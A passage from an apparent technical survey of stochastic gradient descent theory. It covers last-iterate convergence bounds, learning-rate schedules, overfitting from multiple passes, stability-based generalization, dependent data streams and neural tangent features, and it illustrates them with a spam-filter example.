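SGD's small steps limit such jumps, but not by enough. With the tuned step $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, one update changes the loss by at most $G^2\eta=DG/\sqrt T$, so the excess loss could still climb from 0 to $DG$ during the last $\sqrt T$ rounds. This would add only about $DG\sqrt T/2$ to the regret, which the bound of $DG\sqrt T$ allows. The last iterate would then have an excess loss of $DG$, which may be no better than that of the starting point.

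To rule this out, Shamir and Zhang compare the iterates with each other. The regret inequality holds for any comparator that does not depend on the examples still to come, and $w_{T-k}$ qualifies for the rounds from $T-k$ onwards. Measured from there, the distance to the comparator is zero, so only the reaction term remains. For a fixed step $\eta$,

$$\sum_{t=T-k}^{T}\mathbb E\left[F(w_t)-F(w_{T-k})\right]\le(k+1)\frac{\eta G^2}2.$$

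Let $S_k$ be the mean expected loss of the last $k+1$ iterates. The inequality becomes $S_k-\mathbb EF(w_{T-k})\le\eta G^2/2$. Removing $w_{T-k}$ from the mean gives

$$k\,S_{k-1}=(k+1)S_k-\mathbb EF(w_{T-k})\le k\,S_k+\frac{\eta G^2}2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S_{k-1}\le S_k+\frac{\eta G^2}{2k}.$$

Shrinking the window one iterate at a time, from all $T$ iterates down to the last one, adds up to

$$\mathbb EF(w_T)=S_0\le S_{T-1}+\frac{\eta G^2}2\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{T-1}\right)\le S_{T-1}+\frac{\eta G^2}2(1+\ln T).$$

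The ordinary theorem bounds $S_{T-1}$, so the bound for the last iterate exceeds the bound for the average by a logarithmic term. Most of that term comes from the smallest averaging windows. Averaging only the last half of the iterates adds only about $\eta G^2\ln2/2$ to the bound.

At $T=10{,}000$ with $DG=1$, the tuned step gives a bound of about 0.06 on the excess loss of the last iterate, compared with 0.01 for the average. The extra term is proportional to $\eta$, so a smaller step improves the last-iterate bound. Dividing the step by $\sqrt{2+\ln T}$ lowers that bound to $DG\sqrt{(2+\ln T)/T}$, or 0.033.

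### The logarithm is real for standard steps

Shamir and Zhang state their theorem for steps that do not depend on $T$. On a set of diameter $B$, with steps $B/(G\sqrt t)$, the expected excess loss of the last iterate is at most

$$\frac{2BG(2+\ln T)}{\sqrt T}.$$

Harvey and colleagues proved that the logarithm is unavoidable for steps $1/\sqrt t$, even for gradient descent with exact gradients. Their 1-Lipschitz function on the unit ball is a maximum of linear pieces. Each step lowers the piece that is largest at that moment but raises all the pieces that come later, so the loss rises in every one of the $T$ steps, by at least

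$$\frac1{32\sqrt T\,(T-t+1)}$$

in step $t$. These amounts sum to at least $\ln T/(32\sqrt T)$. About half of that total comes from the last 100 of 10,000 steps. Any weighted average of the last $k$ iterates still has an error of at least $\ln(T/k)/(32\sqrt T)$, so only averages over a constant fraction of the run escape the logarithm.

However, the constant in the lower bound is small. At $T=10{,}000$ the bound is 0.003, which is less than the 0.01 that the theory guarantees for a tuned average. It exceeds that guarantee only when $\ln T>32$, or about $8\times10^{13}$ steps, which is more than anyone will run.

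### Schedules that know when the run ends

Gradients do not shrink near a kink, so the iterates oscillate around the minimum if the steps stay too large. *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal* (Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli, 2019) removes the logarithm by shrinking the steps faster towards the end. The schedule keeps the step at $B/(G\sqrt T)$ for the first half of the run, halves it for the next quarter, halves it again for the next eighth, and so on. The last iterate then has an expected excess loss of at most $15BG/\sqrt T$.

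Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, brought the constant down to 1 with a simpler schedule:

$$\eta_t=\frac D{G\sqrt T}\left(1-\frac tT\right).$$

Decaying the step size linearly imitates averaging. With fixed steps, the gradient $g_t$ affects only the $T-t$ iterates after round $t$, so its weight in the average of all $T$ iterates is $1-t/T$. Linear decay gives $g_t$ the same weight in the last iterate. The bound $DG/\sqrt T$ is a special case of a theorem that converts any regret bound into a bound for the last iterate by rescaling the learner's steps.

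Linear decay also does well on deep networks, though the theorem does not apply to them because their losses are not convex. Defazio and colleagues trained ten kinds of network with several schedules, tuning the base step separately for each. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the test error was 33.0 percent with constant steps, 28.4 percent with steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, and 23.1 percent with linear decay. Linear decay matched or beat these classical schedules on all ten problems.

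Both schedules require knowing $T$ in advance. Jain and colleagues conjectured that without knowing $T$, no schedule can reach a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for the last iterate, and the best possible rate is $\ln T/\sqrt T$. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, proved the first claim but refuted the second, showing that the best rate is of order $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$.

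Their schedule makes the standard steps smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln t}$:

$$\eta_t=\frac B{G\sqrt{(t+1)(1+\ln(t+1))}},\qquad \mathbb EF(w_T)-F(u)\le3BG\sqrt{\frac{1+\ln(T+1)}{T+1}},$$

counting steps from $t=0$. The proof runs the suffix argument only over the second half of the run, where all steps are within a factor of two of each other. Moslem Zamani and François Glineur had proved the same rate in 2023 for gradient descent without noise.

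The matching lower bound holds for every schedule fixed without knowing $T$. Its proof uses two simple functions and one hard one. For $G=1$, a single step of size $\eta$ can end with a loss of $\eta$ if the iterate has just reached the bottom of a V and steps up its steep side. A good schedule therefore has no large steps at any time when the run might stop. But the steps cannot all be tiny, because the loss on a flat quadratic can be of order $1/S$ after steps with total length $S$. These two constraints force most steps to be close to $1/\sqrt t$, up to logarithms, and for such steps a version of the function of Harvey and colleagues adds the extra factor to the error. The constant in the proof is only about a thousandth, so the theorem determines the order of growth but not the size of the error in a real run. Restarting an optimal schedule at each power of two gives the $1/\sqrt T$ rate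 at those stopping times, but they become increasingly rare.

The table gives the proven bounds at $T=10{,}000$ when $BG=1$. For bounds that depend on the starting distance $D$, it uses the largest possible value, $D=B$.

| Output | Steps | Needs $T$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | constant | yes | 0.010 |
| Average | $\propto1/\sqrt t$ | no | 0.015 |
| Last iterate, Shamir and Zhang | $\propto1/\sqrt t$ | no | 0.22 |
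| Last iterate, Kornowski and Shamir | $\propto1/\sqrt{t\ln t}$ | no | 0.096 |
| Last iterate, Jain and colleagues | repeated halving | yes | 0.15 |
| Last iterate, Defazio and colleagues | linear decay | yes | 0.010 |

Jain and colleagues' bound has a better rate than Kornowski and Shamir's, but it is smaller only beyond about 26 billion steps.

### Following one run for ever

These bounds control the expected loss at each time. The long-run rate that holds with probability one for a single run can be much slower. Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026), in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*, found that if the gradients only have a bounded second moment, the best such rate for the last iterate is $t^{-1/4}$ up to logarithms, whereas the expected loss can fall like $t^{-1/2}$. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many steps instead of four times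 as many.

Let the steps be $t^{-a}$ and the target error $t^{-b}$. Noise with finite variance can exceed $s$ with probability almost as large as $1/s^2$. To push the loss above the target, the noise in round $t$ must exceed about $t^{a-b}$, which can have probability about $t^{-2(a-b)}$. Such shocks keep recurring unless these probabilities have a finite sum, which requires $a-b$ to be at least about $\frac12$. The learner must also be able to cross flat regions, so the total step length, about $t^{1-a}$, must reach $t^b$, which requires $b\le1-a$. Together, these conditions limit the exponent to $b\le\frac14$, and the best choice is $a=\frac34$.

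If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and the gradient is zero at the minimiser, then moving a distance $h$ from the minimiser raises the loss by only about $h^2$, and the best exponent is $\frac13$. Ou and colleagues prove that step sizes chosen from past gradients cannot improve these exponents. Suitable averages of the iterates achieve better rates, arbitrarily close to $t^{-1/2}$, because one late shock barely changes them.

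The slow rates require rare, very large gradients, which cannot occur when every example's loss is $G$-Lipschitz, as logistic loss is on emails of bounded length. For such losses, Harvey and colleagues proved that on a bounded set the last iterate's error is of order $\ln T\,\ln(1/\delta)/\sqrt T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Choosing $\delta=1/t^2$ at each time $t$ makes the failure probabilities summable, which gives a rate of $(\ln t)^2/\sqrt t$ with probability one.

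### Taking gradients at the running average

All these methods take gradients at the iterates $w_t$, even when they return an average. In *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration*, Ashok Cutkosky instead takes the gradient $g_t$ at the running average $\bar w_t$ and gives the online learner the linear loss $\langle g_t,w\rangle$. The learner still updates $w_t$, but the method uses these points only to form the average.

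The proof needs one identity, $\bar w_t-w_t=(t-1)(\bar w_{t-1}-\bar w_t)$. In expectation, convexity gives

$$F(\bar w_t)-F(u)\le\langle g_t,\bar w_t-u\rangle=\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle+(t-1)\langle g_t,\bar w_{t-1}-\bar w_t\rangle,$$

and, by convexity again, the last term is at most $(t-1)(F(\bar w_{t-1})-F(\bar w_t))$. Moving it to the left gives

$$t\,F(\bar w_t)-(t-1)F(\bar w_{t-1})-F(u)\le\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle.$$

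When we sum over $t$, the left side telescopes to $T(F(\bar w_T)-F(u))$ and the right side becomes the regret. Dividing by $T$ gives the usual bound for $\bar w_T$, the point where the algorithm takes its latest gradient, and the bound holds for every $T$ simultaneously. The lower bound for the last iterate does not apply here because $\bar w_t$ does not follow the plain SGD update.

For Lipschitz losses, this guarantee is no better than that of an ordinary average, but it can be improved when the losses are smooth. Consecutive averages are at most $B/t$ apart, so their gradients are nearly equal, and an "optimistic" learner can use the last gradient as a guess for the next one and update before seeing it. If the gradient noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the error on a bounded set is of order $L/T^{3/2}+\sigma/\sqrt T$, and a further modification improves the first term to $L/T^2$ up to logarithms.

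*Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025) moves the guess from the learner into the conversion. The algorithm computes the gradient at an average that uses $w_{t-1}$ in place of $w_t$, so the gradient is available before the learner chooses $w_t$. This adds an error term that involves the difference between the gradients at this average and at the one that uses $w_t$, and smoothness keeps the term small. Plain online gradient descent then reaches order $L/T^2$ on noise-free problems, the rate of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. With suitable parameters and no constraints, it also follows the same trajectory as that method.

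With one fresh example per step, the noise term $\sigma/\sqrt T$ remains even for smooth losses, because the biased-coin lower bound uses linear losses, whose gradients are constant.

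## Reused and dependent training examples

Every guarantee so far assumes a fresh example at each step. Most training runs go over the same examples several times, and in many data streams each example depends on the ones before it. The regret bound still applies in these cases because it holds for every sequence of losses, but one line of the proof that converts it to a bound on population loss fails.

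### Where the conversion fails

That line is

$$\mathbb E\left[f(w_t;z_t)\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}\right]=F(w_t),$$

and it needs $z_t$ to be independent of $w_t$, which is no longer true once SGD has trained on $z_t$. The regret bound still limits the loss on the reused example, but that loss can be well below the population loss.

Suppose SGD with $\eta=1$ makes two passes over the earlier emails of length 1, no two of which share a word, and that their labels come from coin flips. On the first pass, each email has score 0 when SGD reaches it, so its loss is $\ln2\approx0.693$. The update moves the score by 0.5 toward the label, so the email's loss on the second pass is only 0.474. New emails share no words with the training set, so the population loss is still 0.693.

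The comparator causes no trouble. Since $u$ is fixed in advance, its expected average loss over any number of complete passes is still $F(u)$.

### What a second pass can do

In the email example the second pass makes the recorded losses misleading, but it does not hurt the filter. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that it can also hurt the output. They consider convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded set, with $D$ and $G$ treated as constants. For $K$ passes, with $K$ between 2 and $n$ and $T=nK$ steps in total, the worst-case excess population loss is of order

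$$\frac1{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T,$$

up to a ceiling set by the size of the problem. For one pass the corresponding expression is $1/(\eta n)+\eta$. The travel term has the same form in both, but the term that grows with the step size is larger by a factor of $\sqrt T$. With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the best order for one pass, the excess is of order $1/\sqrt n$ after the first pass and can be a constant after the second.

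The construction uses a large set $U$ of patterns, which are vectors of zeros and ones with $d$ coordinates. Each pattern has ones in $7/16$ of its coordinates, and any two patterns share ones in at most $5/16$ of them. A training example $z$ is a random subset of $U$ that includes each pattern with probability one half. Up to scaling, the main part of the loss is

$$\max\Big(c,\ \max_{v\in z}\langle w,v\rangle\Big),$$

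which stays flat until $w$ points strongly enough towards some pattern in $z$.

A given pattern is missing from all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$. If $U$ has at least $2^n$ patterns, then with probability at least one half, some pattern $u_0$ is missing from every example. Moving $w$ towards $u_0$ leaves every training loss unchanged, because the patterns in the training set overlap too little with $u_0$. But a new example contains $u_0$ with probability one half, so this raises the population loss.

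Another part of the loss has kinks at zero, where the zero vector and vectors along single coordinates are all subgradients. SGD can therefore stay at zero for the whole first pass and then move towards $u_0$ during the second. Zero minimises the population loss. The steps in the second pass go mostly along different coordinates, so $w$ reaches a length of order $\eta\sqrt T$, and the excess loss is of the same order. For runs much longer than $d$ steps, a more complicated kinked term keeps $w$ growing.

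The choice of subgradient depends on $u_0$, and so on the whole training set, but a gradient rule may use only the current $w$ and the current example. Vansover-Hager and colleagues get around this by encoding the past examples in $w$. This cannot work before the first pass ends, because until then the next example is independent of $w$, so it contains any chosen pattern half the time, and its gradient pushes $w$ back.

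The number of patterns with limited overlap grows exponentially with the number of coordinates $d$, so a $d$ proportional to $n$ is enough for $2^n$ of them. The proof uses about $512n$ parameters, or 5.1 million for 10,000 examples.

The constants are less alarming than the rates. For a 3-Lipschitz loss on a ball of radius 1, the proof gives the average iterate an excess loss of about 0.006 after two passes with $\eta=1/\sqrt n$. The one-pass guarantee for the same problem is $5/\sqrt n$, which falls below 0.006 only beyond roughly 600,000 examples.

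A smaller step limits the damage. The best choice is of order $T^{-3/4}$, and it leaves an excess of order $T^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 examples, with constant factors dropped:

| Passes | Best $\eta$ | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

In the worst case it takes $n$ passes to get back to the guarantee of a single one.

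Reuse alone does not cause the failure. Koren and colleagues studied SGD that draws each example at random from the training set, with replacement. In $n$ steps it repeats some examples and misses about 37 percent of the set. On a set of diameter $B$, a weighted average of the iterates still has an expected excess of at most $10BG/\sqrt n$. At step $t$ SGD has used at most $t-1$ different examples, so the next draw is new with probability at least $1-(t-1)/n$. On repeated draws the learner may do better than $u$, but convexity limits this advantage, because the lowest training loss on $n$ examples is in expectation at most $4BG/\sqrt n$ below that of the population minimiser. The new draws therefore still yield a bound, and the average gives more weight to early iterates, when new draws are more common. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that overfitting can set in after about $2n\ln n$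 such steps, which is about 184,000 steps for 10,000 examples. By then SGD has probably drawn every example at least once.

They leave open how fast the loss can rise during the second pass, since their lower bound applies only from the end of that pass. They also leave open whether extra passes can do this kind of harm to linear predictors of bounded length, such as the spam filter. For these predictors, the training loss is close to the population loss for all vectors in the ball at once, so the output could have high population loss only if its training loss were also high.

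### One pass with a large generalization gap

On the first pass, SGD can have a small population loss without a small training loss. Koren and colleagues proved this with a construction whose number of parameters is exponential in $n$. Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced that number to order $n\ln n$ by running their pattern argument in reverse.

Each example now includes a given pattern with probability only $1/(4n^2)$, so a new example almost never contains it. But $U$ is so large that, with probability at least one half, some pattern appears in all of the first $n/16$ examples and in none of the others. This requires $U$ to have about $(4n^2)^{n/16}$ members, a number whose logarithm is of order $n\ln n$. SGD stays at zero for $n/16$ steps and then moves towards that pattern, and no later example reverses this movement. The loss rises on one sixteenth of the training set, while the population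 loss barely changes. With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the excess training loss is at least $1/365$, however large $n$ is.

Any proof that adds the training loss and the gap gives a useless bound here because neither shrinks as $n$ grows, while the regret argument still gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$. Adding a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to the loss does not fix this. Koren and colleagues show that with the standard steps $1/(\lambda t)$, the gap can still be of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$, so making it small would take a penalty too strong for good learning.

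When the individual losses are convex, the training loss can be far above the population loss, but in expectation it is below it by at most order $1/\sqrt n$. It can be much further below if the population loss $F$ is convex but the individual losses are not. Koren and colleagues construct such a problem, where the training loss after one pass is below the population loss by order $\eta^2n$, which is a constant for the usual step size. The bound on population loss still holds there, because its proof only needs the gradients to be unbiased estimates of the gradient of $F$.

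### Algorithmic stability

Since regret fails after the first pass, bounds for many passes usually go through the training loss and the gap. The standard tool for the gap is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the output changes when one training example changes. Write $A(S)$ for the parameters that an algorithm $A$ returns when it trains on the set $S$. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if

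$$\mathbb E\,f(A(S);z)\le\mathbb E\,f(A(S');z)+\varepsilon$$

for every example $z$ and every pair of training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices.

Stability limits the expected gap to at most $\varepsilon$. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z_i$ replaced by a fresh draw $z_i'$. By symmetry, the expected loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i$ equals that of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$, since in both cases the algorithm has trained on the example. By stability, replacing $A(S^{(i)})$ with $A(S)$ changes the expected loss on $z_i'$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Since $A(S)$ was trained without $z_i'$, its expected loss there is the population loss.

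Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this to SGD with convex losses that are smooth with constant $L$. Suppose two parameter vectors at distance $\delta$ take a step on the same example, and let $\Delta g$ be the difference between their gradients. Smoothness and convexity together give

$$\delta_{\text{new}}^2\le\delta^2-\eta\left(\frac2L-\eta\right)\|\Delta g\|^2,$$

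so for $\eta\le2/L$ the two vectors never move apart. Now run SGD on $S$ and $S'$ with the same random choices. The runs can separate only when SGD draws the one example that differs. This happens with probability $1/n$ per step and adds at most $2\eta G$ to the distance. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\eta GT/n$, and the gap is at most $2\eta G^2T/n$. For the averaged parameters the bound is half as large.

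The usual theorem, applied to the training set as if it were the whole distribution, bounds the training loss. Adding the gap gives

$$\mathbb E\,F(\bar w)\le F(u)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}2+\frac{\eta G^2T}n.$$

With the best step, the bound on the excess is $\frac{DG}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2+n/T}$. In the running example with $D=10$, $G=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.173 for one pass and 0.145 for ten, and it never drops below 0.141, while the regret bound gives 0.1 for a single pass. The best step also shrinks, from 0.058 for one pass to 0.007 for ten. If the step stays at 0.1, the bound rises from 0.2 after one pass to 1.06 after ten. For smooth losses, the proof therefore shows that many passes do little harm if the step shrinks, but not that they help.

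Without convexity, a step can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to $1+\eta L$. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume step sizes that shrink like $c/t$, and they bound the generalization gap by order $T^{1-1/(Lc+1)}/n$. They also trained neural networks on pairs of datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks grew more slowly than linearly, even where the proof allows exponential growth, and halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap.

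In 2025, Vansover-Hager and colleagues listed the population loss of multi-pass SGD on smooth convex losses as an open problem. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) gives bounds for two special cases, strongly convex losses and possibly nonconvex losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, a point with a small gradient must have a loss close to the minimum. Preconditioned SGD multiplies each gradient by a matrix $P$. For strongly convex losses and steps of order $1/t$, the excess loss falls like $1/n$ times a quantity that depends on $\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient noise. This trace acts as an effective number of parameters, and it can be small in a model with many parameters if the noise is concentrated in a few directions.

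### Losses with kinks

Near a kink in the loss, two runs can move apart even when they use the same example. With the loss $|w|$ and $\eta=0.1$, one step moves runs at $0.01$ and $-0.01$ to $-0.09$ and $0.09$, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far this can go. Expanding the square for a step on the same example gives

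$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2-2\eta\langle\Delta g,\,w_t-w_t'\rangle+\eta^2\|\Delta g\|^2,$$

where $w_t$ and $w_t'$ are the two iterates. Convexity makes the inner product non-negative, so the squared distance grows by at most $4\eta^2G^2$ per step and the distance by at most $2\eta G\sqrt T$ over the run. Together with the steps on the example that differs, the gap is at most

$$4G^2\left(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}n\right).$$

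They also prove that SGD can be this unstable, up to constants, when the dimension is at least the smaller of $T$ and $1/\eta^2$. For the spam filter with $\eta=0.1$ and one pass over 10,000 emails, the argument for smooth losses bounds the distance between the two filters by 0.2. For hinge loss, which has a kink, the bound exceeds 20, the diameter of a ball of radius 10. The stability bound therefore gives no guarantee for the standard step size even after one pass, whereas the regret bound guarantees an excess of at most 0.1.

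The stability bound has the right order from the second pass on. Vansover-Hager and colleagues add it to a bound on the training loss, and the resulting upper bound matches the lower bound for up to $n$ passes. The term $\eta\sqrt T$ is also why Bassily and colleagues need about $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$ to reach an excess of order $1/\sqrt n$.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yunwen Lei and Yiming Ying, 2020) covers losses between these extremes, whose gradients may change faster than linearly over short distances. It still obtains optimal rates by balancing stability against the number of steps. It also replaces the bound $G$ on the gradients with the loss of the iterates, which gives faster rates when the best achievable loss is small.

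### Full-batch gradient descent and training-loss minimisers

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient of $\widehat F$ on the whole training set at every step, so its second iterate already depends on all $n$ examples and the pattern construction can begin immediately. According to Vansover-Hager and colleagues, Idan Amir and others showed in 2021 that the population loss of full-batch gradient descent can be of order $\eta\sqrt T$ in a dimension exponential in $n$. Roi Livni reduced the dimension to order $n$ in 2024. With $n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt n$, full-batch descent can therefore have constant excess loss after computing $n^2$ example gradients, while one-pass SGD has an excess loss of $1/\sqrt n$ after computing $n$.

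Minimising the training loss exactly does not help either. In the construction with patterns that appear half the time, $u_0$ minimises the training loss but has a constant excess population loss. Vitaly Feldman introduced this type of loss in 2016 to show that $n$ examples may not be enough for a training-loss minimiser to generalise when the number of parameters is of order $n$. The lowest training loss is close to the lowest population loss, but some of the vectors that reach it do not have a low population loss.

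A quadratic penalty rules out those vectors. The minimiser of $\widehat F(w)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ is stable and has a gap of at most $4G^2/(\lambda n)$, while the penalty adds at most order $\lambda B^2$ to the loss. Choosing $\lambda$ of order $G/(B\sqrt n)$ balances the two and gives an excess of order $BG/\sqrt n$.

The table compares the worst cases for convex Lipschitz losses with kinks, with $B$ and $G$ treated as constants.

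| Method | Example gradients | Worst-case excess |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, one pass, $\eta=n^{-1/2}$ | $n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| SGD, two passes, $\eta=n^{-1/2}$ | $2n$ | constant |
| SGD, $n$ passes, $\eta=n^{-3/2}$ | $n^2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Full batch, $n$ steps, $\eta=n^{-1/2}$ | $n^2$ | constant |
| Full batch, $n^2$ steps, $\eta=n^{-3/2}$ | $n^3$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Any minimiser of the training loss | – | constant |
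| Minimiser with quadratic penalty | – | $n^{-1/2}$ |

### When reuse helps

On some non-convex problems, reusing the training data works better than making a single pass. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) studies Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and a response that depends on the input only through a few hidden directions. Suppose there is one hidden direction, $s$ is the input's coordinate along it, and the response is $s^3-3s$. The response is uncorrelated with $s$ but still informative about it, since a very large response implies a large positive $s$.

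For responses like this, one-pass SGD learns nothing about the direction from any number of examples proportional to $d$. For suitable models, multi-pass SGD starts to learn it from a sample of that size after a small fraction of $n$ steps, drawing examples with replacement. When SGD returns to an example, the weights already depend on its response, so the new gradient depends on the response non-linearly and can contain information beyond the correlation. This is consistent with the one-pass theorem, which guarantees a small excess only for convex losses.

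### Streams of dependent examples

In a second pass the dependence never fades, because the training set determines every later example, but in many real streams it does. An email may be a reply to the previous one but have little to do with one from last month. Statisticians call such a sequence mixing. Let $\Pi$ be the long-run distribution of the examples, and let $F$ be the expected loss under $\Pi$. The mixing coefficient $\beta(k)$ is twice the expected total variation distance between $\Pi$ and the conditional distribution of the example $k$ steps ahead given the examples so far. It is zero for independent examples.

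Agarwal and Duchi (2011), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, repair the broken line by testing $w_t$ on a later example. Given the examples that produced $w_t$, one that arrives $\tau$ steps after the last of them has nearly the distribution $\Pi$, so the expected loss of $w_t$ on it is within $BG\beta(\tau)$ of $F(w_t)$, when both are measured relative to $u$. The regret bound involves the loss of the current iterate on that later example, though, not that of $w_t$. The two iterates are $\tau-1$ steps apart, and each step of online gradient descent moves the parameters by at most $\eta G$, so swapping them costs at most $(\tau-1)\eta G^2$. On a set of diameter $B$ this gives, for every $\tau\ge1$,

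$$\mathbb E\,F(\bar w)-F(u)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta G^2}2+BG\,\beta(\tau)+(\tau-1)\left(\eta G^2+\frac{2BG}n\right).$$

When $\tau=1$ and $\beta(1)=0$, this is the theorem for independent examples. Otherwise, the terms in $\eta$ add up to $\eta G^2(2\tau-1)/2$. The best step size makes the main part of the bound $DG\sqrt{(2\tau-1)/n}$, so the guarantee is roughly what $n/(2\tau-1)$ independent examples would give.

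Suppose each email in a stream repeats the previous one with probability one half and is otherwise a fresh draw. Then $\beta(k)$ is at most $2^{1-k}$. With $D=10$, $B=20$, $G=1$ and 10,000 emails, the best choice is $\tau=10$, and the bound is 0.51, compared with 0.1 if the emails were independent. Most of this increase comes from the generality of the method, since a learner that skipped the repeats would have about 5,000 independent emails and a bound of 0.14.

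If $\beta(k)$ falls exponentially, $\tau$ needs to grow only like $\ln n$, and the rate stays $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms. With slower mixing, the bound weakens. For example, if a worst-case version of the coefficient falls like $1/k$ and the steps are of the standard order $1/\sqrt t$, Agarwal and Duchi's high-probability bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$ up to logarithms. They prove this by splitting the run into $\tau$ interleaved subsequences, each close to a martingale, and applying Azuma's inequality to each.

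The requirement that the learner moves slowly is necessary. In their counterexample, $z_t$ is $1$ or $-1$, the loss is $wz_t$ with $w$ in $[-1,1]$, and $z_t$ is a new fair coin flip with probability $p$ and otherwise equals $z_{t-1}$. A learner that always plays $w_t=-z_{t-1}$ has an expected total loss of $-(1-p)n$. For $p=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$ this is $-9{,}000$, compared with about $-350$ for the best fixed comparator. Dividing the regret by $n$ would give an excess population loss of about $-0.87$, but every $w$ has population loss zero, so the true excess is zero. The learner's low loss comes from predicting the next example, which a fixed parameter vector cannot do.

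Dependence also affects how one evaluates the trained filter. If the filter is used right after training, the next emails are still related to the last training emails. Agarwal and Duchi show that the filter's expected average excess loss over the next $m$ emails is at most its excess population loss plus $BG\beta(\tau)+(\tau-1)BG/m$, so the difference fades over a long test.

Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, extend the idea to any batch learning algorithm trained on mixing data. The batch algorithm itself need not be stable, because the stability condition applies to an online learner used only in the proof. They show that exponential weights satisfies this condition. Their bounds equal those for independent data plus a term that depends on how fast the sequence mixes.

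## Why the loss of a wide network is nearly convex close to its starting weights

The regret proof needs each loss to be convex in the parameters, and a neural network's loss is not. Suppose a network gives an email $x$ the score $h(w;x)$. Its loss on the example $z=(x,y)$ is

$$f(w;z)=\ell\big(h(w;x),y\big),\qquad\text{for instance}\quad \ell(s,y)=\ln\left(1+e^{-ys}\right).$$

The function $\ell$ is convex in the score $s$, but a network's score, unlike the linear spam filter's, depends non-linearly on $w$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a cost convex in the network's function is in general highly non-convex in the network's parameters.

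The proof uses convexity only in the inequality $f_t(w_t)-f_t(u)\le\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle$. The earlier model that outputs $ab$ violates it at $(0,0)$, where the gradient is zero but the loss is 1 higher than at $(1,1)$. Gradient descent started at $(0,0)$ never moves, so its regret against $(1,1)$ is $T$. A very wide network also violates the inequality, but only slightly if $w_t$ and $u$ are both close to the starting weights.

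### Neural tangent features and the tangent kernel

Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, first work this out for a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$h(w;x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma\big(\langle w^{(r)},x\rangle\big).$$

Each unit has its own weight vector $w^{(r)}$. It computes a score as a linear filter does, then applies a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$, called the activation. The network sums the results with signs $a_r=\pm1$, which stay fixed during training. The parameters $w$ consist of all the vectors $w^{(r)}$, and $m$ is the width of the network.

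The first $m/2$ weight vectors start as independent standard Gaussian draws. The other half start as copies of the first, but their signs $a_r$ are opposite, so the units cancel in pairs and $h(w_1;x)=0$ for every $x$.

Close to $w_1$, the score is approximately its first-order expansion:

$$h(w;x)\approx h(w_1;x)+\langle\phi(x),\,w-w_1\rangle,\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_wh(w_1;x).$$

The entries of $\phi(x)$ are the neural tangent features of $x$. The part of $\phi(x)$ that belongs to unit $r$ is

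$$\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_1^{(r)},x\rangle\big)\,x,$$

a copy of the email multiplied by the slope of that unit's activation at the start. With a three-word dictionary and four units, an email has twelve tangent features. The expansion is linear in $w$, so it is a linear filter that uses $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$, and the whole convex theory applies to it. It can still compute non-linear functions of the email because the slopes depend on $x$ non-linearly.

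The inner product of two feature vectors is the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle=\langle x,x'\rangle\,\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\sigma'\big(\langle w_1^{(r)},x\rangle\big)\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_1^{(r)},x'\rangle\big).$$

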